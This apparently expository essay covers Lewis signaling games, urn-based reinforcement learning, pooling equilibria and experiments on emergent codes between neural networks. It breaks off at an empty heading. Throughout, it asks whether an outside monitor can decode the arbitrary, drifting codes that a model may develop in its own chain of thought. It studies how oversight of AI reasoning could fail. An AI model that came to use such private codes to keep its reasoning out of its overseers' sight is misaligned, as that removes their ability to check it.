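# Arbitrary codes in learned self-communication, and how far a monitor can decode them

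## What is a signaling game, and when does a system play one with itself?

A signaling game is a model of communication with two players, a sender and a receiver. The sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. The payoff to both depends on whether the act suits the state. The philosopher David Lewis introduced the model in *Convention* (1969) to explain how words could get their meanings by convention even though the first speakers had no language in which to agree on one. The signals mean nothing at first. Any meaning they acquire comes from how the players use them, and a different use would often have worked just as well.

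One person or system can be both sender and receiver. Someone who writes a shopping list is sending a message to their later self in the shop, and a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers is producing text for its own later steps. Lewis's model doesn't guarantee that an outsider who reads such messages will understand them, or will notice if they have misunderstood.

### The lantern code

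Lewis's best-known example comes from the American Revolution. In the version that Longfellow's poem made famous, the sexton of Boston's Old North Church can find out how the British troops will attack, and Paul Revere has to arrange the defenses without seeing for himself. They agree that the sexton will hang one lantern in the church tower if the British come by land and two if they come by sea. Lepore and Stone, in *David Lewis on Convention*, set the story out as a game and point out that the reverse code would have worked equally well. The lantern code is a convention because the sexton and Revere need to follow the same code but have no reason to care which one.

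The states in this game are the two routes of attack, the signals are one lantern and two, and the acts are a land defense and a sea defense. Both players get a payoff of 1 if the defense suits the attack and 0 if it does not. The sender's rule takes each state to a signal, the receiver's rule takes each signal to an act, and the two rules together are a code. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) defines a signaling game in general as a set S of states with a probability for each, a set M of messages, a set A of acts, a sender's rule σ: S → Δ(M), a receiver's rule ρ: M → Δ(A), and a payoff u(s, a). Δ(M) and Δ(A) are the sets of probability distributions over M and A, so either player may choose at random. The payoff depends only on the state and the act, so hanging one lantern rather than two does not by itself change what either player gets.

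Lewis assumed the players were rational people who know a good deal about each other. The philosopher Brian Skyrms dropped that assumption in 1996 and showed that natural selection can produce the same codes, as Planer and Godfrey-Smith recount in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*. Reinforcement learning can also produce them, as can any other process that keeps successful behavior and discards the rest. The model therefore applies to bacteria and neural networks as well as to people.

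*Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) defines two notions of equilibrium that recur in this literature. A code is a Nash equilibrium when neither side could do better by changing its own rule alone. It is a strict Nash equilibrium when any such change would leave the side that made it worse off. Lewis used "signaling system" only for a code in which every state leads to the right act.

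### Two states, sixteen codes

Suppose the two attacks are equally likely. The sexton has four pure (non-random) rules. Two give each attack its own signal, and two show the same lanterns for both attacks. Revere also has four pure rules. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms, 2008) lists these rules, and combining each of the sexton's with each of Revere's gives sixteen codes. The table shows how often each code leads to the right defense.

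| Sexton's rule | Revere: land for one, sea for two | Revere: sea for one, land for two | Revere: always land | Revere: always sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One if by land, two if by sea | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Two if by land, one if by sea | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Always one lantern | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Always two lanterns | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Two codes always succeed, two always fail, and the other twelve succeed half the time, because in those twelve Revere prepares the same defense whatever the British do. Swapping "one lantern" and "two lanterns" in both players' rules turns either of the codes that always succeed into the other.

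The perfect codes are also the only strict equilibria. Four more codes, in the bottom right corner of the table, are weaker equilibria in which the sexton shows the same lanterns every night and Revere ignores them. The sexton gains nothing by varying the lanterns because Revere isn't looking, and Revere gains nothing by looking because the lanterns never change. Sending the same signal in several states is called pooling, and sending it in every state, as the sexton does here, is total pooling. In each of the remaining ten codes, at least one player could improve the outcome by changing strategy alone.

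In the codes that always fail, the sexton gives each attack its own signal and Revere misreads every one. Shea and colleagues observe that signals in such a code carry exactly as much information about the state as signals in a perfect one. An outside observer who knows the sexton's rule and sees the lanterns can raise the probability of the actual attack from one half to 1, a gain of one bit, whether or not Revere uses the signal sensibly. The observer therefore can't tell whether the code works from a record of attacks and lanterns alone, and needs to see the defenses too. Even then, as Lepore and Stone point out, one lantern could mean "the British are coming by land" or "prepare the land defenses", and Lewis's theory gives no way to choose between the two in a case this simple.

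### How the number of perfect codes grows

With n states, n signals and n acts, and one right act for each state, there are n! signaling systems, or perfect codes (n! is n × (n − 1) × … × 1). Two states that shared a signal would lead to the same act, which could be right for only one of them, so a perfect sender's rule gives every state its own signal. There are n! such rules, and only one receiver's rule completes each. As n grows, the number of perfect codes rises, but their share of all pairs of pure rules falls. There are 6 perfect codes among 729 pairs for three states, 24 among 65,536 for four states, and 3,628,800 among 10²⁰ for ten states.

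Skyrms notes that permuting the signals of one signaling system produces another. If the sender's rule is f, the receiver's rule is g and the permutation is π, the new sender applies π after f, and the new receiver undoes π before applying g. The two changes cancel, so every state leads to the same act as before. The same reasoning applies to imperfect codes, in any game where the choice of signal doesn't itself affect the payoffs.

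A code's partition is the way it groups states under shared signals, and its labeling is the choice of signal for each group. Reshuffling the signals changes only the labeling. All n! perfect codes have the same partition, with each state in its own group, so only their labeling is arbitrary.

The sender and receiver can also settle on a worse code, one that doesn't distinguish every state. In a three-state example from Skyrms, the sender uses signal 3 for state 1, uses signal 1 for both state 2 and state 3, and never uses signal 2. The receiver answers signal 1 with act 3, which is right in state 3 and wrong in state 2. The sender could use signal 2 to separate those two states, but the receiver would answer it with act 3 as well, so the sender has no reason to try it. This is an equilibrium, and it is called partial pooling. Whether learning can get stuck there depends on the learning dynamics,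 so it can't be determined by counting equilibria.

### Messages to a later self

*Convention for One* (2026) gives the example of Kate, who has to take a pill well before breakfast and often takes it when she wakes in the night. Later she cannot remember whether she took it, so she starts tipping the bottle over once she has. This is the two-state game again. The states are "taken" and "not taken", and the signals are a tipped bottle and an upright one. The sender is the earlier Kate and the receiver is the later Kate. An upright bottle could just as easily have meant "taken".

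Most philosophers since Lewis have treated conventions as belonging to groups. Andrei Marmor argued in 1996 that nobody can have a convention with himself, because coordination problems come from not knowing what the other party does, and a person knows his own past behavior. But Kate's difficulty is that she does not know hers. *Convention for One* replies to Marmor that memory is often harder to use and less dependable than a private code. Lewis mentioned a convention among "different time-slices of the same man" in 1975, but seems to have thought the case unusual and not literally a convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), however, reads Henri Poincaré and Rudolf Carnap as allowing that a lone thinker could lay down a convention.

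In *Sender-Receiver Systems Within and Between Organisms* (2013), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith applies the model to memory in general, which he treats as communication between an earlier and a later self. The present self leaves marks that carry information the future self will need. The comparison fits best where writing and reading are separate operations, as with a diary or the tape of a Turing machine, the idealized computer that prints symbols on a strip and reads them back.

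The model fits the brain less well. Some researchers, among them Randy Gallistel and Adam King, argue that brains must contain a read/write memory much like a computer's. In the mainstream view, as Godfrey-Smith describes it, the brain has a "write-activate" memory, in which experience leaves traces that affect later behavior without being read. If that view is right, it is hard to separate the signal from its user. Genes depart from the model in a different way, because cells read them but evolution, which shaped them, is not a sender. Godfrey-Smith classes them with what biologists call cues, signs such as rain clouds that a reader can use, although that use hasn't shaped how they are produced. Likewise, an outsider may learn a great deal from a by-product of a network's computation even if the by-product plays no part in the network's communication with itself.

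Planer and Godfrey-Smith add that systems fit the model to varying degrees, and that people, having grown up among words and maps, see senders and receivers too readily. They also say that signs inside an organism serve for computing at least as much as for passing on information. For example, an animal that hides food may need to know which of two items it hid more recently. If a stronger neural connection stands for a more recent hiding, the animal only has to compare two strengths. If the strengths had no systematic relation to time, it would need to know the answer for every pair in advance. A system that computes with its own signals therefore has a reason to order them in the same way as the things they stand for. This narrows the choice of labeling but does not settle it, since a weaker connection could stand for a more recent hiding equally well.

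### What changes when both players belong to one system

Signals between strangers can convey less when their interests diverge. Planer and Godfrey-Smith cite the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, whose 1982 model supports fewer distinct signals as interests move apart, until signals convey no information. This obstacle mostly disappears in self-communication, where sender and receiver are stages or parts of one system. People are a partial exception, because they sometimes take precautions against their own future preferences. A network whose training rewards only the final answer comes closer to Lewis's ideal of common interest than people do, because every step that led to the answer receives the same reward.

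The two sides also learn together. In a single network, the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, may do both the writing and the reading, so one round of training can change both rules at once without a partner having to agree. *Convention for One* similarly predicts that private conventions will be less stable than public ones, because only one person has to change. But it treats this as a difference of degree, since private conventions can also persist. Its example is a student who sticks with the first programming language they tried because learning another would take work.

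Finally, no third party has to understand the signals. Matthew, another character in *Convention for One*, writes "CER" for cereal on his grocery lists, which work if he can read them. According to *Revolutionary Secrets*, a history of codes in the American war of independence, only Revere and his friends in Charlestown understood the lantern code. A British officer could have seen the entire signal without knowing which route it stood for. Revere wanted that secrecy, but a network trained for success can end up with a private code even if secrecy isn't a goal, because the payoff doesn't depend on whether an onlooker understands the signals.

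### Three kinds of learned code

Experiments on neural networks differ in where the signals come from, and a result about one arrangement need not hold for another.

In one arrangement, two separate networks learn a code together from scratch. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) uses a simple version of the game. The sender sees an input and produces a sequence of integers, which the receiver uses to pick out the same input from several candidates. Training treats the pair as a single network, passing corrections back from the receiver's choice, through the message, to the sender. The integers have no prior meaning, so training can give them any meaning.

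A single network can also write symbols for its own later steps to read, as Matthew does with his journal. If it has never been trained on human language, its symbols, like the integers, have no meaning at the start. But such a network may also carry information forward in its internal state, in which case the visible symbols are only part of the message.

In the remaining arrangement, a language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing before anyone trains it to succeed at tasks, so its words start with meanings that outsiders already know. Its chain of thought is the text it writes for itself before answering. Each step adds a word or part of a word, and later steps read what earlier ones wrote. The match with Lewis's game is imperfect because later steps can still see the original question, but without the chain of thought they would have to redo the earlier work. Similarly,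 Matthew could go back and look in the cupboard, but his list saves him the trip.

*Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) describes an experiment that separates the stages explicitly. The models' weights stay fixed and only their instructions change. The receiving model first writes down a compact rule and its working, and a later stage uses that analysis to name an object. The sending model's answering stage likewise receives finished working and an instruction not to redo it. The receiver also gets its own rule back on the next turn. So each model plays a signaling game with itself as well as with the other model.

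*Reasoning in Reference Games* formalizes what it means to start from known meanings. Each message has a conventional denotation, the set of states to which it applies. The payoff, however, depends only on whether the receiver's interpretation matches the actual state: 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. Two players who both swapped the words "left" and "right" would therefore score exactly as before. Human meanings give learning a starting point, which may matter a lot, but a reward for success alone does nothing to preserve them.

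Any system that writes to itself raises three questions. Which code will training produce, when many would work equally well? Will the signals keep their original meanings? And can a monitor, an outside observer who sees only the signals and the behavior, tell what the signals mean? The answer to the third question depends on the first two. If training settled on the code by chance, the monitor can't deduce it from the system's task alone, and if the meanings change later, a translation that was once correct will be of little use.

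## How does trial and error arrive at a code, and can it get stuck?

The sexton and Revere could arrive at a working code without discussing one if they play many times and tend to repeat what has worked. The simplest such rule is Roth-Erev learning, which Alvin Roth and Ido Erev described in 1995. Each player picks an option with a probability proportional to the reward that option has earned so far. The players don't have to reason about each other or even know that they are in a game.

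We can picture the rule with urns. The sexton has one urn for each route of attack, holding balls marked "one lantern" and "two lanterns". Revere has one urn for each signal, holding balls marked "land" and "sea". When the British come, the sexton draws a ball from the urn for their actual route and hangs the number of lanterns it shows. Revere draws from the urn for the signal he sees and prepares that defense. Both then put their balls back. If the defense suited the attack, each adds another ball of the same kind to the urn he drew from. If it didn't, the urns stay as they were.

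### Three nights by hand

*Learning to signal* (Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, 2009) starts every urn with one ball of each kind and makes the two states equally likely. On the first night every draw is therefore a coin flip, and the defense has an even chance of being right. Suppose the British come by land, the sexton draws "one lantern", and Revere draws "land". The sexton's land urn now holds two "one lantern" balls and one "two lanterns" ball, and Revere's one-lantern urn holds two "land" balls and one "sea" ball.

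On the second night, if the attack comes by land, Revere can choose the right defense after either signal. The sexton hangs one lantern (2/3) and Revere defends the land (2/3) with probability 4/9, or the sexton hangs two (1/3) and Revere defends the land (1/2) with probability 1/6. If the attack comes by sea, the probability that the sexton hangs one lantern and Revere defends the sea is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and the probability that the sexton hangs two and Revere defends the sea is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Averaged over the two routes, the chance of success is 37/72, or about 51%.

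That is barely better than a coin flip, but the successes no longer divide evenly between the two codes. A success that fits "one if by land, two if by sea" now has probability 25/72, and a success that fits the reverse code has probability 12/72. Only successes add balls, so the next balls added are about twice as likely to strengthen the code that succeeded first. If the next success pairs two lanterns with sea, the ratio becomes four to one.

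| | Land urn (one : two) | Sea urn (one : two) | Chance of success | Fits "one if by land" | Fits the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 : 1 | 1 : 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| After a success by land with one lantern | 2 : 1 | 1 : 1 | 37/72 | 25/72 | 12/72 |
| After another by sea with two lanterns | 2 : 1 | 1 : 2 | 5/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 |

The table leaves out Revere's urns because they always match the other player's. Both players add a ball for the same pairing of route and signal at the same moment.

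A second lucky success can also undo the progress from the first. If the second success had come with one lantern for the sea route, the odds of drawing "one lantern" would be two to one in both of the sexton's urns. The lanterns would then carry no information about the route, so the chance of success would be back at 1/2.

Argiento and colleagues proved that such setbacks don't last. With probability 1, the share of successful plays tends to 1, and each of the two perfect codes is the outcome half the time. Their argument follows a single quantity. Write *x* for the share of the sexton's balls that belongs to each pairing of route and signal, and let

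Q = x(land, one) · x(sea, two) − x(land, two) · x(sea, one).

Q is zero exactly when the lanterns carry no information. The chance of success is 1/2 + Q²/2D, where D is the product of the shares belonging to each route and each signal, so it never falls below one half. When Q is not zero, another play moves it further from zero on average. An uninformative mixture of balls is therefore unstable, and whether Q first becomes positive or negative depends on chance.

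If the urns start with unequal numbers of balls, the players still reach a perfect code, but they are generally more likely to reach some perfect codes than others, even though all of them have the same payoff.

### A code that is right two times in three

With three states, luck can select a bad code as well as a good one. Barrett (2006), in *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, ran the urn game with three equally likely states, three signals and three acts, and printed the contents of the urns from a run that had gone wrong after a million plays. With the signals renumbered, the players were doing this:

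| State | Signal | Act |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 (56% of the time) or 2 (44%) | A |
| B | 3 | B (62%) or C (38%) |
| C | 3 | B (62%) or C (38%) |

The receiver always chooses the right act in state A. States B and C share a signal, so the receiver has to guess between them and is right in half of those cases, whatever mixture of guesses it uses. The overall success rate is 2/3.

The sender cannot improve on this alone. In state A it already succeeds every time. In states B and C, signal 3 at least sometimes leads to the right act, while signals 1 and 2 always lead to act A. The receiver cannot improve on it alone either. Signals 1 and 2 come only from state A, so act A is the best response to both. Signal 3 comes equally often from B and C, so no response to it does better than any mix of acts B and C.

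Giving signal 2 to state C would fix the problem. But if only the sender changes, the receiver still answers signal 2 with act A, and the success rate drops from 67% to 54%. If only the receiver changes, the sender still uses signal 2 for state A, and the rate drops to 52%. The players would have to change together, and Roth-Erev learning gives them no way to coordinate that.

The earlier three-state example of partial pooling had an unused signal, whereas here the spare signal is a synonym for another. *Some dynamics of signaling games* (Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, 2014) explains that in models of evolving populations, newcomers can spread by using an unused signal well, and that in the pooling codes that persist, every signal is used.

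Perfect codes differ only in their labeling, but in a code of this kind, which states are pooled also depends on chance. The players could have pooled A with B, or A with C, and still been right two times in three.

Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, proved that this can happen in urn learning no matter how long the simulations run. Their result can be pictured by drawing a line between each state and every signal that remains in use for it. A state with several lines has synonyms, and a signal with several lines is a bottleneck. Learning has a positive probability of ending in any given pattern where every state and every signal has a line and no line joins a state with synonyms to a bottleneck. Perfect codes meet this condition, and so does the code above, where A has two signals of its own and B and C share the third.

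The theorem covers any number of states and signals, as long as the states are equally likely. Hu and colleagues also proved that the expected payoff rises on average from play to play and converges, but it can stop at 2/3. The theorem doesn't give the size of the probability, so the evidence for that comes from simulations.

### How often it happens

Barrett ran each game for a million plays at a time, with as many signals and acts as states.

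| States | Runs that failed to reach a perfect code |
|---|---|
| 3 | 9.6% |
| 4 | 21.9% |
| 8 | 59.4% |

For three and four states, a run counted as a failure if its success rate ended below 80%. For eight states the cutoff was 87.5%, the rate of a code that loses one state in eight. Most of the failed eight-state runs ended between 75% and 87.5%. Every run in every game did better than chance, so even the failed runs produced a code, though an imperfect one.

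More practice helps only up to a point. In the four-state game, the failure rate was 32% after ten thousand plays, 22% after a million, and 19% after a hundred million, though the last figure rests on only 100 runs. Extra signals help much more. One extra signal cut the three-state failure rate from 12% to 1.5% in a smaller set of runs, and with two extra signals Barrett saw no failures. The extra signals remained in use as synonyms.

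Changes to the learning rule can help or hurt. When players also removed a ball after each failure, 99.2% of four-state runs succeeded, against 78.1% without the penalty. Removing two balls lowered success to 76.0%. In the eight-state game, even the one-ball penalty was too harsh, and only 18.5% of runs ended above 87.5%. Randomly disturbing the players' memories worked better. Barrett multiplied every ball count by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 after each play, and all 100 runs approached a perfect code, whether there were three, four or eight states. Whether players get stuck therefore depends on both the game and the learning rule.

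### When one state is much more common

Even the two-state game is not guaranteed to reach a perfect code if one state is likelier than the other. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, proved this for the replicator dynamics, a model of a large population in which strategies spread if they earn more than average. Almost every starting mixture of strategies leads to a perfect code when the two states are equally likely, but when one is likelier, a nonzero share of starting mixtures leads to a population that ignores the signals and always chooses the act for that state.

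Suppose nine attacks in ten come by sea and the sexton's lanterns are still random. Revere is right 90% of the time if he always defends the sea but only half the time if he follows the lanterns, so he does better by ignoring them. When the two routes are equally likely, he is right half the time either way, so following the lanterns does no harm and trial and error can reinforce a slight pattern in them. Skyrms, in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, notes that pooling becomes more likely as the gap between the probabilities widens.

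Barrett's urns behaved the same way with three states. When the probabilities were 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, 69 of 100 runs reached a perfect code. At 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, only 12 did, and at 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, none did. In that last game, 37 runs ended with a success rate of 80%, which a receiver can get by always preparing for the most common state. A rare state may never get its own signal because the players lose little by overlooking it.

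### A learning rule that avoids the trap

Shearer (2025), in *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence*, traces pooling to the fact that, with ordinary urns, a sender who sees state B draws only from the urn for state B. Nothing in that urn shows that signal 1 is already used for state A, so the sender can gradually come to use the same signal for both states.

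Shearer's rule gives the sender one urn per *signal*, filled with balls for *states*, instead of the reverse. The sender considers the signals in a fixed order. It draws from the urn for signal 1 and sends that signal if the ball matches the state it sees. Otherwise it moves on to signal 2, and so on. If no ball matches, it stays silent and the play earns nothing. The receiver has one urn per act, filled with balls for signals, and goes through the acts in the same way. States now share each signal's urn, so once state A fills most of the urn for signal 1, a sender that sees state B will nearly always pass over that signal.

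Shearer states that this rule reaches a perfect code with probability 1 for any number of states, whatever their probabilities. But the written proof assumes that all the proportions settle at 0 or 1, and shows only for two states that they must then form a perfect code. Shearer describes the larger cases as the same argument with more terms. Simulations with up to seven states are consistent with the general claim. In a five-state game whose rarest state came up about once in 78 plays, 99.1% of 10,000 runs had better than a 99.9% chance of success after ten million plays.

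The rule removed pooling, but the labels were still arbitrary, and different runs arrived at different perfect codes. The fixed order made the players more likely to use the first signal for the most common state, but in that five-state game they did so in only 47.5% of runs.

### One message for every rule

Neural networks can get stuck in the same way, but more severely. *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (Capone, 2026) describes a game played by two small networks. A speaker receives two to four worked examples of a rule that turns one colored grid into another, and emits eight symbols from an alphabet of 32. An executor receives the symbols and a new grid, but never the examples, and has to produce the right output. The symbols have no meaning at the start. The networks share no weights, so this is communication between two systems rather than self-communication,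 but the basic problem of settling on a code from scratch is the same.

Each rule chains together one to three of thirty basic operations, such as rotating the grid, recoloring cells or letting them fall to one side. To test whether the code extends to new rules, Capone held some combinations out of training, then checked whether any training rule did the same thing as a held-out one, apart from a change such as rotating the grid or swapping colors. Only 6 of 212 held-out pairs had no such match in training, compared with 100 of 300 held-out triples. The scores below are the share of attempts at those 100 triples in which the executor got the entire grid right.

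Capone trained the speaker in two ways. Under reward training, the speaker received only a measure of how well the executor did with each message. Under gradient training, the executor's error passed back through the symbols, so the speaker also received information about how each symbol should have been different. In both cases, the speaker had already been trained separately to perceive the grids.

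| Speaker's training | Order of the rules | New three-step rules solved |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Staged: single operations, then pairs, then triples | 15.8% |
| Reward | All from the start | 2.3% |
| Reward | Pairs first, then singles, then triples | 3.2% |
| Reward plus a term for informative messages | All from the start | 15.0% |
| Gradient | Any of the three orders | 18.4–19.3% |

None of these scores is high, mostly because the task is hard. Even when Capone let the speaker send unrestricted numbers instead of symbols, the executor solved only 19.2%. In the runs that scored 2.3%, the speaker sent nearly the same message whatever examples it saw.

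This is total pooling, and it persists for the same reason it did with the sexton and Revere. The executor learns to ignore a message that never varies, and after that the speaker can't raise its reward by changing the message. Gradient training escapes total pooling because the error passed back through the symbols carries information about what the executor needed, and a score alone does not.

Staged experience keeps the speaker from entering the trap. The first stage has only a few dozen equally likely operations, and a constant message does measurably worse than one that distinguishes them. By the time the harder rules appear, the executor already uses the speaker's messages.

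The added term works more directly. For each position in the message, it takes the entropy (a measure of spread) of the speaker's symbol probabilities averaged over a batch of examples, then subtracts the average entropy for the individual examples. The result is zero if the speaker's probabilities are the same for every example and positive if they depend on what it sees. The term pushes the speaker to distinguish between examples, but it uses nothing from the executor and favors no particular pairing of messages with rules, so the labeling remains as arbitrary as before.

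Varied messages are not enough for the executor to succeed. When Capone rewarded the executor only for cells that the rule changes, the speaker used about twice as many distinct messages for the thirty operations, but half of the operations still shared one message and the executor solved only 1.9% of the new triples. Across 50 reward-trained runs, success correlated strongly with how often the message identified the rule (rank correlation 0.92). This correlation doesn't prove that missing information was the failing codes' only defect, but a test with new listeners also suggests it was.

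For that test, Capone froze the speaker and trained a fresh executor on its messages. The executor solved 11 to 12% of new triples from the successful reward codes and 15% from the gradient code. It solved at most 3% from the failing speakers' codes, and about 0.4% when Capone shuffled the messages among examples. So an outsider can learn the successful codes, at least if it has the correct outputs to learn from, as this executor did.

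Swapping messages confirmed that the original executor relied on them too. When it received the message for a different example, it almost never completed a whole grid, and its share of correct cells on held-out pairs fell from 81% to 36% under reward training and from 87% to 35% under gradient training.

### Labels and maps

The two kinds of training produce similar scores but quite different codes. The contrast is clearest in a larger experiment, where the speaker had to name up to 319 families of rules from ARC-1, a set of visual reasoning puzzles. With 239 families, the reward-trained speaker used only about 50 messages. It used them consistently, but many families shared each message, so a decoder that Capone fitted to half of the examples identified the family in 9% of the rest. The figure was 42% for the gradient-trained speaker, and chance was 0.4%.

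Messages in the gradient code rarely repeat exactly. A decoder that looked for identical messages identified only 22% of families, while one that looked for the most similar message identified 42%. Capone describes the reward code as a set of labels and the gradient code as a graded map in which each rule has its own region. A dictionary of exact messages would therefore miss much of the information in the gradient code. For the reward code, the dictionary would be short and reliable within its limits, but many entries would cover several rules that seem unrelated, in groupings that bear little relation to how people describe the rules in English.

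Allowing longer messages or a larger alphabet didn't make the labels more specific. Doubling the length to sixteen symbols left identification at 9 to 10%, and quadrupling the alphabet lowered it to between 4 and 8%. Neither code's messages were made of recognizable parts. The message for a two-step rule contained the name of one of its steps in 4% of cases in the code trained by reward and 2% in the one trained by gradient, compared with about 1% expected by chance.

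### Which tasks are at risk?

Capone also ran a pilot with a pretrained language model. Two adapted copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, played the game with 32 symbols that had no English meaning. Under reward alone, the code collapsed in all eight runs, four with staged experience and four without, so the staging that helped the small networks didn't help here. Adding the term for informative messages produced an informative code in seven of the eight checkpoints that Capone evaluated, and those seven solved 6 to 8% of new triples, compared with 1.3% for a control. The pilot is small and its reward differs from that of the main experiment, but it is some evidence that the collapse isn't limited to tiny networks.

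Not every task leads to collapse. Capone tried six more sets of rules. Under reward training with all the rules present from the start, the speaker collapsed on every subset of the original thirty operations except one, a random selection of seventeen. On a different set of seventeen operations, it never collapsed, even after Capone added six near-duplicates. None of four factors predicted which sets were at risk: the number of operations, how easily the speaker confuses them, how much partial credit one operation earns for another's output, and how much the message is worth to the executor. For now, finding out whether a set of rules will produce a one-message code requires training on it and counting the messages.

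## What does the task settle about a code, and what does it leave to chance?

In Lewis's game, a wrong act earns nothing, however close it is to the right one. Many tasks give partial credit for near misses, which can determine which states share a signal (the code's partition) but not which signal they share (its labeling).

### Four numbers and two messages

Suppose the sender sees 0, 1, 10 or 11, each equally likely, and can send only message *a* or message *b*. Some numbers must share a message, and which ones should share depends on the receiver's task.

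In a reconstruction task, the receiver guesses the sender's number, and the loss is the square of the difference between the guess and that number. The best guess for a message is the average of the numbers that share that message. If 0 and 1 share a message, the best guess is 0.5 and the loss is 0.25. If 0 and 11 share one, the best guess is 5.5 and the loss is 30.25.

In a discrimination task, the receiver sees two candidates in random order and has to pick the sender's number. The other candidate, the distractor, is drawn independently from the same four numbers. The receiver can identify the sender's number if the code assigns the distractor to the other message, but otherwise has to guess. When each message covers two numbers, the receiver has to guess half the time, so its chance of success is ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾.

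| Numbers that share a message | Reconstruction: average squared error | Discrimination: chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| {0, 1} and {10, 11} | 0.25 | 75% |
| {0, 10} and {1, 11} | 25 | 75% |
| {0, 11} and {1, 10} | 25.25 | 75% |
| {0} and {1, 10, 11} | 15.17 | 69% |
| All four | 25.25 | 50% |

Only one partition is best for reconstruction, but all three even splits are equally good for discrimination. One of those splits, {0, 11} and {1, 10}, is useless for reconstruction. Both groups average 5.5, so the receiver would do just as well without a message.

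Swapping *a* and *b* changes none of these figures, so reconstruction has two optimal codes and discrimination has six. An observer who knows that the players have reached an optimal reconstruction code can work out the whole code after seeing one number with its message. For an optimal discrimination code, the observer needs to see two or three numbers with their messages.

### Credit for near misses

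Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, proved a general version of this contrast. They call a code semantically consistent if inputs that share a message are on average more alike than inputs picked at random. To test a code, draw one input at random and a second from those that share its message. The expected squared distance between the two has to be smaller than for two independent draws. Since that distance is twice the variance, the condition is

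E[Var(X | message)] < Var(X),

where X is the input. In the number game Var(X) is 25.25. The grouping {0, 1} and {10, 11} passes easily with 0.25, and {0, 11} and {1, 10} fails. But {0, 10} and {1, 11} also passes, with 25, so the condition is a weak one. A code meets it if the messages carry any information at all about where the average input lies.

The proof for reconstruction starts from the receiver's best answer, which is again the average of the inputs that share the message. The sender's loss is then the variance of the inputs within each message, weighted by how often the message occurs. K-means clustering minimizes the same quantity when it sorts data into k groups around k centers. If the players improve in turns, they follow the steps of the k-means algorithm. The sender moves each input to the message whose answer is nearest, and the receiver then moves each answer to its group's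 new average. If the groups start as {0, 10} and {1, 11}, with answers 5 and 6, the sender's first move changes them to {0, 1} and {10, 11}.

The total variance is fixed and equals the variance within groups plus the variance between them, so minimizing one maximizes the other. If any available code has some variance between its groups, then every optimal code does too, and is therefore semantically consistent.

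For discrimination, the best receiver discards every candidate that would have produced a different message and guesses among the rest. Its success depends only on how many distractors happen to share the target's message. With one distractor, the chance of success is

1 − ½ Σ P(m)²,

where P(m) is the probability of message m. The formula contains the sizes of the groups and nothing about their contents. It is highest when all messages are equally common, and Ben Zion and colleagues show that the same holds for any number of distractors. A sender could therefore assign inputs to messages at random, in equal numbers, and have an optimal code. The assignment has to stay fixed afterward, since a sender that chose afresh each time would convey nothing.

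Ben Zion and colleagues give an example using the numbers from 1 to 6 and from −1 to −6, in which each of six messages stands for a number and its negative. With one distractor, the receiver picks the right number 11 times in 12, yet every group averages zero, so the code fails the test for semantic consistency. Each message still has an obvious meaning, the absolute value of its two numbers. The code fails because the test measures similarity by ordinary distance, which Ben Zion and colleagues explicitly assume tracks meaning. Whether a grouping looks arbitrary therefore depends partly on which similarities an observer checks.

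The theorems also assume that the receiver can follow any rule and that the players reach an optimal code. They show only that discrimination permits inconsistent codes, not that networks will learn them.

Asking the receiver to name the input does not fix the partition if near misses earn nothing. In the "reconstruction" game in *Emergent Communication* (Rita, Tallec and colleagues, 2022), the receiver assigns a probability to every possible input, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave the right one. All three even splits of the four numbers tie again under that rule, because each leaves the receiver with two equally likely answers.

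### Shapes and digits

Ben Zion and colleagues then trained neural networks on both tasks, using computer-generated images of a single colored shape and the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. Each message had four symbols from an alphabet of ten, which allows 10,000 messages. The discrimination receiver had to find the sender's image among 41 candidates. The reconstruction receiver produced an image, and the researchers counted the candidate closest to that image as the receiver's choice.

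The test of consistency compared the variance among images that shared a message with the variance after shuffling the images among the messages and keeping group sizes the same.

| Images | Training task | Messages used | Right image picked | Variance within messages | After shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Reconstruction | 307 | 32% | 1,334 | 2,555 |
| Shapes | Discrimination | 252 | 62% | 2,280 | 2,794 |
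| Digits | Reconstruction | 2,524 | 88% | 372 | 1,030 |
| Digits | Discrimination | 402 | 79% | 1,226 | 1,785 |

Reconstruction produced the more consistent codes, as the theory predicts. On shapes, it did so even though its networks were only half as good at picking the right image.

In theory, discrimination should favor using as many messages as possible, but the discrimination networks used fewer than the reconstruction networks did, and on digits only about a sixth as many. Ben Zion and colleagues leave this discrepancy to future work.

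The discrimination codes were also far from random, with variance 18% below the shuffled figure on shapes and 31% below it on digits. A plausible reason is that similar images produce similar activity inside a network, and so tend to produce the same message even when the payoff doesn't require it. The design may have strengthened this tendency, because the part of each sender that reads images had learned to reconstruct them before either game began and stayed fixed afterwards.

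The same paper defines a stricter property, spatial meaningfulness, which requires that inputs with *similar* messages also be more alike than average. It proves that codes learned for reconstruction have this property if the receiver does well enough and its answers change only gradually as the message changes. Such a receiver limits the labeling a little, since neighboring messages can't stand for very different inputs. But the players could still swap two symbols throughout the code without doing any worse. The experiments did not settle whether trained codes have the property. Clusters of similar messages had only 3% to 9% less variance than shuffled ones, and on digits, discrimination did slightly better than reconstruction.

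### Codes that work on noise

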